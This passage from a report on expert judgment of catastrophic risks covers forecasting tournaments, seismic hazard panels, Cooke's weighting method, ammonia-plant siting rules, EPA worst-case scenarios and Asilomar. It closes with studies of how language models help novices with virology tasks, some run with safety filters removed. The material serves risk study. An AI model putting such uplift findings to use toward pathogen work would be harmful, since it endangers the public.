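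These differences could reflect bias, since people may come to see a risk the way their employer would like. They could also reflect knowledge, since engineers know more about how waste containers fail and biologists know more about what radiation does to cells. Or they may have existed before people took their jobs, because someone who distrusts nuclear power is unlikely to apply to a company that builds reactors. A survey that questions each person once cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after they changed jobs.

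The toxicologists' answers about cancer are the best evidence of bias here, because industry toxicologists were less confident in animal tests when the result was bad for industry. Knowledge may explain part of this. Cancer tests usually give animals much higher doses than people receive, which is a legitimate reason to doubt a positive result, but toxicologists outside industry presumably know that too.

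Some of the disagreement is about values rather than facts. The life scientists in Barke and Jenkins-Smith's survey also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. This moral view can easily affect the answer to a vague question about how dangerous nuclear waste is. A Canadian repeat of the toxicology survey, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, found that technical judgments were associated with worldviews and gender as well as employer. Slovic, in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argues that worldviews influence scientists most at the limits of their expertise. Estimates of the worst CBRN risks are usually well beyond those limits. An assessor can reduce the problem by asking separately how often something will happen and whether it is acceptable.

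Among specialists in nuclear weapons, the effect of background is harder to find. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, generalists with an accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Experts who worked for governments tended to give lower probabilities of nuclear catastrophe and those in advocacy groups higher ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found no relationship between the fields and the estimates of 36 experts and forecasters who took part in three workshops. People in the same field differed so much that a difference between fields would have been hard to see.

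A panel with two physicists, two biologists and two officials may therefore still miss much of the range of opinion. Williams and colleagues sought that range more directly by asking people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Their sample was still selective. They emailed 514 specialists, and 239 people registered, of whom 171 had enough experience and 110 finished the first survey. The survey was only in English, and very few participants came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East.

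### Specialists and superforecasters

Experts on a subject are not necessarily good at estimating how likely events are. Superforecasters have shown that they are, at least for events a few months ahead. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated the chances of global disasters, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

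The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and from the 2024 survey. In the first and third rows, a catastrophe means that more than about 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
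| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural or engineered pathogens by 2100 | 1.01% | 0.012% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 (2024 survey) | 5% | 1% |

The experts were more worried every time, and the gap was widest for extinction. Dividing each group's nuclear medians gives a rough idea of why. The experts' figures imply about a 7% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction, and the superforecasters' about 2%. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Forecasters also disagreed about how to count past uses of nuclear weapons. Some counted one or two in 77 years, and others counted none, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far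 too small to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. One team noted that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

The disagreement within each group was larger than the gap between the groups. In 2024 the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters gave estimates from 0.15% to 2.3%. About a quarter of the experts were therefore no more worried than the typical superforecaster.

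The medians are also not fully consistent with each other. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 a smaller group of superforecasters gave a median chance of only 1% that they would kill 10 million people by 2045. Any war that killed 800 million people would also have killed 10 million, so the second figure ought to be higher. The shorter period does not explain the difference, because the two figures are equivalent to about 0.07% and 0.05% a year.

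The experts in the tournament were not typical of their fields either. The institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about human extinction. The pathogen figure comes from seven specialists, and Williams warns that they do not represent biosecurity experts in general.

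Four months of argument changed few minds, although participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Some participants blamed the format instead. Replies to a comment could take more than a week, most teammates were anonymous, and about half the experts dropped out. A better-organised debate might have changed more minds, but nobody has shown that it would.

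By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant into the top sixth.

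The specialists generally expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four AI measures, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median specialist had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

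None of this shows who is right about extinction. Participants who did well on the resolved questions and those who did badly were equally worried about the year 2100.

### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so analysts rely on specialists to judge where they could start, how often, and how hard the ground would shake. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory collected such judgments for the NRC, and EPRI collected them for the utilities. Livermore mostly questioned individuals and combined their answers. EPRI used six teams, each with several kinds of earth scientist, who worked from a shared set of data and met at workshops.

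Livermore's estimates were generally higher. For Peach Bottom, the medians differed by a factor of about six, and the averages differed by much more. One of Livermore's five specialists on ground shaking had chosen a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did, which raised Livermore's average far more than its median.

Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues explain in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998) that such disagreements had led to disputes about how much shaking a plant should be able to withstand. One study came from the regulator's side and one from the industry's, so there was an obvious reason to suspect bias. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly paid for a committee to examine the problem. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study, chaired it.

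The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that the results differed because of procedure rather than science. In support of this, Livermore's estimates fell towards EPRI's when Livermore questioned specialists again in the early 1990s, with clearer questions and more feedback.

Under the 1997 guidance, analysts should represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold if they had all studied the same evidence. The experts do not have to reach a consensus, but each must weigh every credible model, including those of rivals, rather than promote a favourite. An "integrator" runs the discussions and is responsible for the final probabilities. The integrator normally aims to give the experts equal weight, but may give less to someone who cannot defend their view when questioned. Simple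 questions may need only one analyst who reads the literature and talks to a few specialists.

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the guidance and thought its most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since built on the guidance, because its rules require reactor owners to address the uncertainty in earthquake estimates.

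The procedure should make two studies of the same site agree more closely, which helps regulators. But both could still be wrong, because they represent the same body of opinion. The 2011 earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident was much stronger than Japan's official assessments had allowed for in that area. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for American nuclear waste, 25 specialists took part in a very thorough study. For the rarest earthquakes, their combined judgments implied shaking so violent that other scientists doubted the rock could transmit it.

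### From a question to a number

An elicitation should start with a question that has only one meaning. Williams and colleagues asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, an outcome anybody could check afterwards. Participants in Carnegie's workshops estimated how likely a crisis was to escalate, with no time limit except the length of the crisis. Nuclear specialists expected the crisis to end quickly, and some said a one-year limit would hardly matter. Forecasters expected events to take longer, and said they would have given lower probabilities with such a limit. "Nuclear use" also included a test in a remote place outside the country's own territory. Anyone who missed that was answering a different question from the others, like the chemical engineers who disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" meant.

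Experts then need practice with small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The effect is probably smaller among experts, but even if it were a thousand times smaller, their estimates would still differ by a factor of 1,000. Analysts can help by giving experts familiar comparisons, such as the chance of dying in a car crash, and by warning them about overconfidence. In experiments, when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the truth, it usually does so much less than 90% of the time.

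Next, each expert answers alone. Analysts commonly ask for three values: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. They often ask for the extremes first, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They should also check whether the answers are consistent. In the 2024 survey, 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one forecast that contradicted their other answers or their written reasons. An example of a contradiction would be saying that a catastrophe becomes less likely if a treaty is signed and also less likely if it is not. Williams and colleagues discarded the contradictory forecasts, but an interviewer could have asked what the person meant.

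Experts make their first estimates before any discussion, so that everyone has already formed an opinion. At Carnegie's workshops, participants argued about how a crisis might escalate but did not reveal their numbers, which made it harder to copy a senior colleague. Discussion helps most when people have different information. The ammonia store teams' estimates came much closer together once they all assumed the same pipe length and hours of use. The tournament's participants could not settle their disagreement about the end of the world by looking up facts like these.

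Finally, the experts answer again in private. The analyst should keep both sets of answers and ask the experts why they changed their minds. A narrower range of answers reflects better knowledge if somebody pointed out a mistake, but it is misleading if a lone dissenter gave in because they felt outnumbered.

### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on a test. Before the real questions, the experts answer perhaps ten or twenty questions from their own field to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, they give the same three percentiles (5th, 50th and 95th), which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in those intervals.

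The analyst measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones:

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fall in each interval and p is the expected share. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

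In this invented example, three experts answer 20 questions each:

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 56% |
| More precise | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 44% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.5 | 0.04% |

The overconfident expert gives the narrowest ranges, but 10 of the 20 true answers fall outside them, when only two should. That expert therefore gets almost no weight. The analyst often sets a minimum calibration score and ignores anyone below it, then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for the real question.

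The best evidence for the method comes from a 2017 analysis by Abigail Colson and Cooke of 33 studies. They calculated the weights from some of the test questions and then tried them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies, which would happen by luck about once in 1,000 times. But this success depended on counting narrow ranges as an advantage. Cooke's weights produced ranges that were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but somewhat less well calibrated on the remaining questions. An assessor who mainly wants to avoid a nasty surprise might reasonably prefer equal weights. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage for Cooke's weights in a smaller set of studies.

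Luck also affects the weights. One in ten perfectly calibrated experts will score below about 0.1 on calibration, and so get less than a tenth of the weight of an equally informative expert who scores 1. Sometimes one or two experts get nearly all the weight, which removes a minority view that the 1997 guidance would have kept.

The greatest difficulty with catastrophes is finding suitable test questions. An analyst can test a virologist on unpublished infection data, but not on how often laboratories start pandemics. Twenty questions are also too few to show whether someone can tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with views on long-term risk, so weighting people by accuracy would probably have changed the combined estimates very little.

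Some researchers instead score people on how well they predict what others will say. In the 2024 survey, the third of experts who were worst at predicting the expert median for nuclear catastrophe gave a median of 25% themselves, while the best third gave 2%. The most worried experts may have poor judgment, or they may have overestimated how many others share their view, as people with unusual opinions often do. An unusual opinion can also be correct.

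### Three estimates and three averages

Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of a disaster at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by three:

(0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001) ÷ 3 = 0.0034, or about 1 in 300

The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, which is 1 in 10,000. The median, the middle estimate, is also 1 in 10,000. The agreement between the last two is a coincidence, as changing one estimate shows:

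| Method | Original estimates | Lowest becomes 1 in a trillion | Highest becomes 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 300 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,600 |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The arithmetic mean doesn't show that one expert's estimate accounts for 99% of it, or that the other two experts put the risk at least 30 times lower than the mean. The geometric mean doesn't show how likely the disaster would be if the most worried expert were right. One very confident optimist can also pull it down almost without limit, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. The median would be the same if all three experts had said 1 in 10,000, so it doesn't show that they disagree.

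The choice of average should depend on why the experts disagree. If they use three rival models that are equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. Lipsitch and Inglesby reasoned this way when they argued that even a small chance of error in Fouchier's model set a minimum for the risk of a laboratory pandemic. The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are estimating the same thing with random errors, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median is safest when some people may have misunderstood the question. Williams and colleagues used it because it is simple and extreme answers hardly affect it.

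The difference matters when an analyst converts the probability into expected harm. If the disaster would kill a million people, the arithmetic mean gives about 3,400 expected deaths a year and the other two methods give 100. Surveys of rare disasters usually report medians, which can understate the expected harm if a worried minority might be right. None of the three methods corrects for experts who rely on the same evidence. If two of the three experts took their estimates from the same paper, the analyst has less information than three independent estimates would provide.

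### When one number is not enough

In an extreme case from the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, participants' estimates of the chance that a crisis between the United States and China would lead to all-out nuclear war differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis were repeated every second, one participant would expect such a war after about 11 seconds, and another only after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Carnegie therefore reported medians and the ratio between the 85th and 15th percentiles, so that a few extreme answers would not determine the result.

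Part of the spread came from multiplying probabilities across several steps. Someone who sees a 10% chance of escalation at each of five steps gets 1 in 100,000 overall, while someone who sees a 1% chance at each gets 1 in 10 billion. But participants also disagreed about which steps were most likely to lead to all-out war, which a median of the final probabilities would hide. On average, a participant's figures implied a 70–75% chance that such a war would come about by the route that participant considered most likely, yet in every scenario the group was split between at least five favoured routes.

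Analysts also need to report the full spread when estimates fall into separate groups, or are as scattered as those in the Boddie survey of biological attacks. If there are only a few experts, the analyst can list every estimate beside the assumption that most affects it. For a hundred experts, it is usually enough to give the quartiles, the extremes and the main reasons for high and low answers.

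Officials making a decision may still want one number. They can check whether they need one by repeating their calculation with each expert's estimate. Suppose a safeguard would be certain to prevent a $10 billion loss that might otherwise occur in the coming year. On the three experts' estimates, it would be worth up to $100 million, $1 million or $10,000. If it costs $5,000, it is worth buying on all three estimates, and if it costs $200 million, it is worth buying on none. At $10 million, it is worth buying on the arithmetic mean but not on the median or geometric mean, so the officials need to know that the case for it depends on one expert's estimate.

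## Ranking the risks and deciding while experts disagree

A ranking of risks depends on the rule for comparing them as well as on the estimates. With the same estimates, one rule can rank a frequent small accident above a rare catastrophe and another can rank it below. For many years Dutch and French officials used different rules to decide how close to a chemical plant people could live. When experts applied both rules to the ammonia store, the distances depended more on which team did the calculation than on which rule it used.

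### Two risks and three rules

Suppose a region faces two possible accidents. Accident A kills 10 people and happens about once in 100 years. Accident B kills 10,000 people and happens about once in a million years. Officials could compare them by expected deaths, by the worst case, or by how far each exceeds a frequency limit that gets stricter as deaths rise. This example uses the Dutch limit, which allows an accident that kills N people to happen at most 0.001 ÷ N² times per year.

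| Rule | Accident A | Accident B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.01 | A |
| Deaths in the worst case | 10 | 10,000 | B |
| Actual frequency divided by the permitted one | 1,000 | 100,000 | B |

More research might not settle which accident ranks first. If B's true frequency is anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million per year, A still ranks first by expected deaths and B still ranks first by the limit. Experts could therefore disagree about B's frequency by a factor of 1,000 without changing either ranking. Officials would do better to discuss whether 10,000 deaths at once are worse than 10,000 deaths spread over many accidents.

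Under the Dutch limit, deaths in one large accident count as worse than the same number of deaths spread over smaller ones. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer, so the permitted number of expected deaths falls by a factor of ten. One argument for this is that a very large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community. The argument against it is that each death is equally bad however many others die, so money spent on meeting the limit might save more lives elsewhere. The limit is also strictest for the rarest accidents, whose frequencies are the hardest to estimate.

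### One plant under two countries' rules

Lauridsen and colleagues used the ammonia store to compare the Dutch and French approaches as they were around 2000. The Dutch rules were based on probability and limited individual risk, which is the yearly chance that an accident would kill someone who was always at a given spot. The limit on individual risk was 1 in 100,000 near existing plants and 1 in a million near new ones. The limit that gets stricter as the number of possible deaths rises applied to the risk to groups.

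The French rules were based on the consequences of set scenarios, however unlikely. Officials drew one zone where the gas could kill about 1% of people and a wider one where it could cause irreversible injury. The table gives the teams' calculated distances in metres. The French distances are for a pressurised tank rupturing in calm weather, and the Dutch ones are averages around the plant.

| Team | French zone, deaths | French zone, injuries | Dutch zone, existing plant | Dutch zone, new plant |
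|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,650 | 6,350 | 565 | 1,325 |
| 2 | 820 | 1,510 | 125 | 925 |
| 3 | 3,800 | 9,700 | 1,310 | 1,676 |
| 4 | 1,360 | 3,150 | 545 | 820 |
| 5 | 570 | 1,510 | 530 | 1,150 |

A town planner would have gained or lost more land by switching to another team's figures than by switching from one country's rule to the other's. For any one team, the Dutch zone for a new plant and the French zone for deaths differ by a factor of 2.3 at most. Between teams, the French zone for deaths differs by a factor of almost seven. On the figures of teams 2 and 5, the Dutch zone is larger than the French zone for deaths, although people generally expect rules based on consequences to keep houses further away. That expectation does hold for the French injury zone.

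Lauridsen and colleagues considered the rupture of a ship's tank the worst scenario and the rupture of the pressurised tank the second worst. But in calm weather, the teams' estimates of how far away the ship's tank rupture could kill people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, and Teams 2 and 5 found that it would kill people over a shorter distance than the pressurised tank rupture. A rule based on the worst case is hard to apply when experts disagree about which case is worst.

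Accounting for probability does not reliably reduce the disagreement. Hourtolou argues that risk zones vary less than the distances for a single accident, because smaller, more likely accidents balance the rare, severe ones. This is true of the Dutch zone for a new plant, where the teams differed by a factor of two, but not of the zone for an existing plant, where they differed by a factor of ten.

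The plant failed the group limit on every team's estimate, partly because the coordinators had exaggerated the population nearby. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the limit allows 10 deaths, and the teams' estimates ran from 20 to 2,000. Because the limit squares the number of deaths, this 100-fold disagreement about deaths became a 10,000-fold disagreement about how badly the plant failed. On the lowest estimate, such accidents would have to become four times rarer, which better valves might achieve, while on the highest they would have to become 40,000 times rarer, and the plant would probably have to close.

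### How both countries changed their rules

According to Hourtolou, the worst-case distances for toxic gas under the French rules were often impractically large because towns already surrounded the plants. Inspectors, outside experts and companies then negotiated smaller zones without explicit criteria, so similar plants in different parts of France ended up with quite different zones. Although the rules ignored probability, the negotiators could consider it privately, and nobody could check their reasoning.

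In September 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, killing 31 people and damaging 26,000 homes, according to IRMa, a French institute for major risks. A law of July 2003, which AIDA (2003) reproduces, requires companies to consider how likely an accident is, how fast it would develop and how severe it would be. It also created local prevention plans that can restrict building. In Risques-Infos' *PPRT, les collectivités à l'heure du premier bilan* (2023), an association of local authorities reports that the authorities had approved 378 of these plans, covering 800 municipalities, by December 2023. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, calls the plans' implementation unfinished.

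The Netherlands moved partly in the other direction, though it kept the individual limit of 1 in a million per year. The group limit had always been guidance that local councils could depart from if they gave reasons. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) explains that an evaluation found the curve of frequencies and deaths poorly matched how councillors and residents thought about danger. Since January 2024 officials have instead used "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic gas, where an accident could kill people indoors. Inside these areas, councils must still consider the chance of a large accident, but they don't have to calculate the curve.

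Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, a draft decree from 2026, would extend the toxic gas areas to main transport routes. The ministry argues that the new approach gets councils to consider measures the old calculation left out, such as turning a building so that its exits face away from the danger. That is an advantage, but councils lose a common standard for deciding when a plan is too dangerous. The province of South Holland still tests some plans against the old guidance, according to its *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024).

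The attention areas also still depend on probability. In the 2020 version, an accident counted only if its frequency exceeded 1 in a billion per year, and officials were discussing a cut-off of 1 in 100 million. At the ammonia store, the 1-in-a-billion cut-off would include a rupture of a truck's tank on every team's first estimate, but the 1-in-100-million cut-off would exclude it on two teams' estimates. The rules also end every toxic gas area at 1.5 kilometres, so experts' disagreements about what happens farther away don't affect the map, though they may still matter to the people who live there.

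### What a worst case tells the neighbours

Under a 1996 rule, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has companies publish two scenarios instead of choosing between them. Sites that hold large quantities of certain chemicals must analyse a worst-case release. For a toxic gas, they generally assume that the largest container empties within ten minutes in calm weather, and that no alarm or automatic valve helps. Most sites must also describe a more likely alternative release, with ordinary weather and working safeguards. For each scenario, they report how far the danger would extend and how many people live within that distance.

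Companies don't have to estimate a probability for either scenario. The alternative scenario only has to be more likely than the worst case, so one company may choose an accident that happens once every 20 years while another chooses one that happens once every 20,000 years. Residents therefore can't use the reports to compare the chance of an accident at two plants.

Chemical companies objected that publishing the worst cases would frighten people about events that would almost certainly never happen. Campaigners for the public's right to know replied that residents should learn how a plant could harm them, and that publicity would encourage companies to store smaller amounts of dangerous chemicals. Both sides had a point, but the population figures are easy to misread. In 2003 GAO reported that each of 123 sites had more than a million people living within the worst-case distance. That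 figure counts everyone in a circle around the site, but the wind would carry a cloud in one direction. If the cloud covered a twelfth of the circle and people were evenly spread, it would reach about 83,000 of every million. The full circle is still useful for emergency planning, because nobody knows in advance which way the wind will blow.

Some evidence suggests that companies responded. In *Preventing Toxic Terrorism* (2006), the Center for American Progress, a think tank that favoured stricter rules, identified 284 sites that had switched to safer chemicals or processes. The reasons given for switching included security after September 2001, so the reports cannot account for all of the change.

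The FBI objected instead that a searchable national database would help terrorists choose targets. Congress restricted access in 1999, and from 2000 people could read the worst-case scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms but not copy them. The restriction was a reasonable response to the threat, but it made the scenarios much less useful to residents deciding where to live.

### The 1987 ranking

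In 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and damage to property and other things people value. No problem ranked near the top of all four lists, so to produce an overall ranking the staff would have had to decide how much each kind of harm mattered, a question that also arises in the dispute over dirty bombs. They had little data and relied heavily on judgment.

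They then compared their rankings with opinion polls and with the agency's own efforts.

| Problem | Staff's view of the risk | Public concern | EPA's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for nature and property | Low | Low |

EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its staff's risk estimates. One reason is that Congress, which answers to voters, writes the agency's laws and sets its budget. EPA had strong powers over waste sites and very few over the air in people's homes.

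The public may have had good reasons to disagree with the staff, who deliberately left out whether people had accepted a risk voluntarily and who benefited from it. A family may reasonably be angrier about a company's leaking drums than about radon, a natural gas that seeps from the ground, even if the radon is more likely to kill them. But ignorance probably played a part too, since many people had never heard of radon.

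The ranking also covered only the risk that remained under existing controls. Waste sites may have ranked low partly because the government was already spending so much on them. If so, moving the money elsewhere would have raised the risk.

The largest risk is not always the best place to spend the next dollar. Suppose that $1 million a year would halve the deaths from accident A, and $50,000 a year would halve those from accident B. Each death avoided would cost $20 million for A and $10 million for B, so officials should start with B, although A kills ten times as many people on average. EPA's staff left the cost of reducing each risk out of their ranking, so it could show where lives might be saved but not which measures to fund.

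### Planning around the worst case

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Worst Cases* (2006) that planners should ask what is possible as well as what is probable. His argument is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and nobody can estimate its probability well. In 2008 the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, well above the ground the reactors stood on. The company doubted the earthquake forecast behind the figure and asked for more study. Moving some emergency generators uphill would have cost very little compared with the accident three years later, so the company did not need to know whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 a year.

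Such examples are persuasive partly because we know how they ended. Planners also receive warnings about disasters that never happen, and they can't prepare for all of them. People can imagine almost any disaster, and they can always make a scenario worse by adding another failure.

American officials ran into this problem with environmental reviews. From 1978 federal agencies had to include a worst-case analysis when they lacked important information about a project. In 1983 a court required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo in Galveston Bay. That seems a sensible thing to ask of a plan for an oil port, but critics complained that the rule had no natural stopping point. In 1986 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality replaced it. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only those supported by credible scientific evidence.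 (The council withdrew all its rules for these reviews in 2025.)

Requiring credible evidence rules out pure invention, but people can still disagree about what is credible, as they did over Fukushima. In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives. Lower courts had found the earthquake forecast too unreliable to establish that the executives should have foreseen the tsunami.

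The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also objects in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) that precautions have worst cases of their own. A country that closes its reactors to avoid a meltdown may burn more coal, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. Considering only the worst case of acting, or only the worst case of not acting, largely decides the question in advance. Treating every small chance as a certainty is also expensive. Officials who did this for a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss could spend up to $10 billion to prevent it, which is 100 times the expected loss of $100 million.

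Hourtolou describes a compromise that French nuclear engineers use for accidents so severe that no safeguard could contain them, such as the sudden rupture of a large pressure vessel. If the calculated frequency is below 1 in a million per year, they build the vessel with wider safety margins and inspect it more closely, rather than design the plant to survive a rupture. This puts limited attention where it can do some good, but it relies on a frequency too low to verify from experience.

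### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses could escape and spread cancer. Others, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, thought restrictions unnecessary. No accident had happened and there were hardly any data, so nobody could calculate the risk.

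The participants agreed on precautions without agreeing on the risk. Scientists had voluntarily paused some of the experiments in 1974. The participants recommended that most resume, with stricter containment for those that seemed more dangerous, and that a few wait. For many experiments, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, a second barrier that did not depend on workers following instructions.

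The National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in stages from 1978. By then scientists had tested some of their fears. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

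In hindsight, the original rules seem to have delayed useful research unnecessarily, but nobody knew that in 1975. The delay lasted only a few years for most experiments, whereas releasing a dangerous organism could have been irreversible. Starting with strict rules made sense because scientists could do experiments to find out whether to relax them. The same approach would work less well for a risk that no safe experiment can test, since there might never be enough evidence to loosen the rules.

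A more serious criticism is that the conference left out deliberate misuse. The organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety. This probably helped the participants reach agreement in under four days. But the Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetic techniques, and containment rules for careful scientists could not stop it. A 50th-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 did discuss biological weapons.

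Considering misuse in 1975 would have made the decision harder, because misuse requires different precautions. A laboratory can tighten its containment if an experiment turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but scientists cannot take back a published method from somebody who wants to use it to make a weapon.

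## What experts dispute about AI-enabled misuse, and what experiments show

Specialists in AI-enabled misuse disagree about who would gain most from an AI system, which kind of system matters most and which weapons deserve most attention. Most of the relevant experiments test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a laboratory trial in 2025, beginners with language models were no more likely to finish a set of biology tasks than beginners with only the internet. In tests done on a computer, models of the same generation more than tripled the share of biology questions that beginners answered correctly. Both results can be correct, though they seem to conflict, because laboratory work requires more than right answers.

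### A test that a model passed early

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%. They also estimated the risk if AI reached certain levels of ability by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to identify what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments.

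Most participants expected AI to match a top team on the test after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that helped write the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The risk has not necessarily risen to 1.5% a year. Someone who expects a result after 2030 but is asked to imagine it in 2026 will probably imagine that AI has advanced faster in every way, not just on one test. A few months after o3's result, the institute asked 77 other experts and forecasters a similar question about 2028. Their median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also included epidemics that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups were not identical, but the comparison gives no sign of a fivefold rise.

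The experts in the first survey also thought safeguards could work. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models off the open internet and protected them against users who try to trick them, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk, though nobody had yet tried them together.

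### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report recruiting 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

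All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received instruction only in safety and had to work out for themselves which materials and methods to use. Three core tasks stood in for part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

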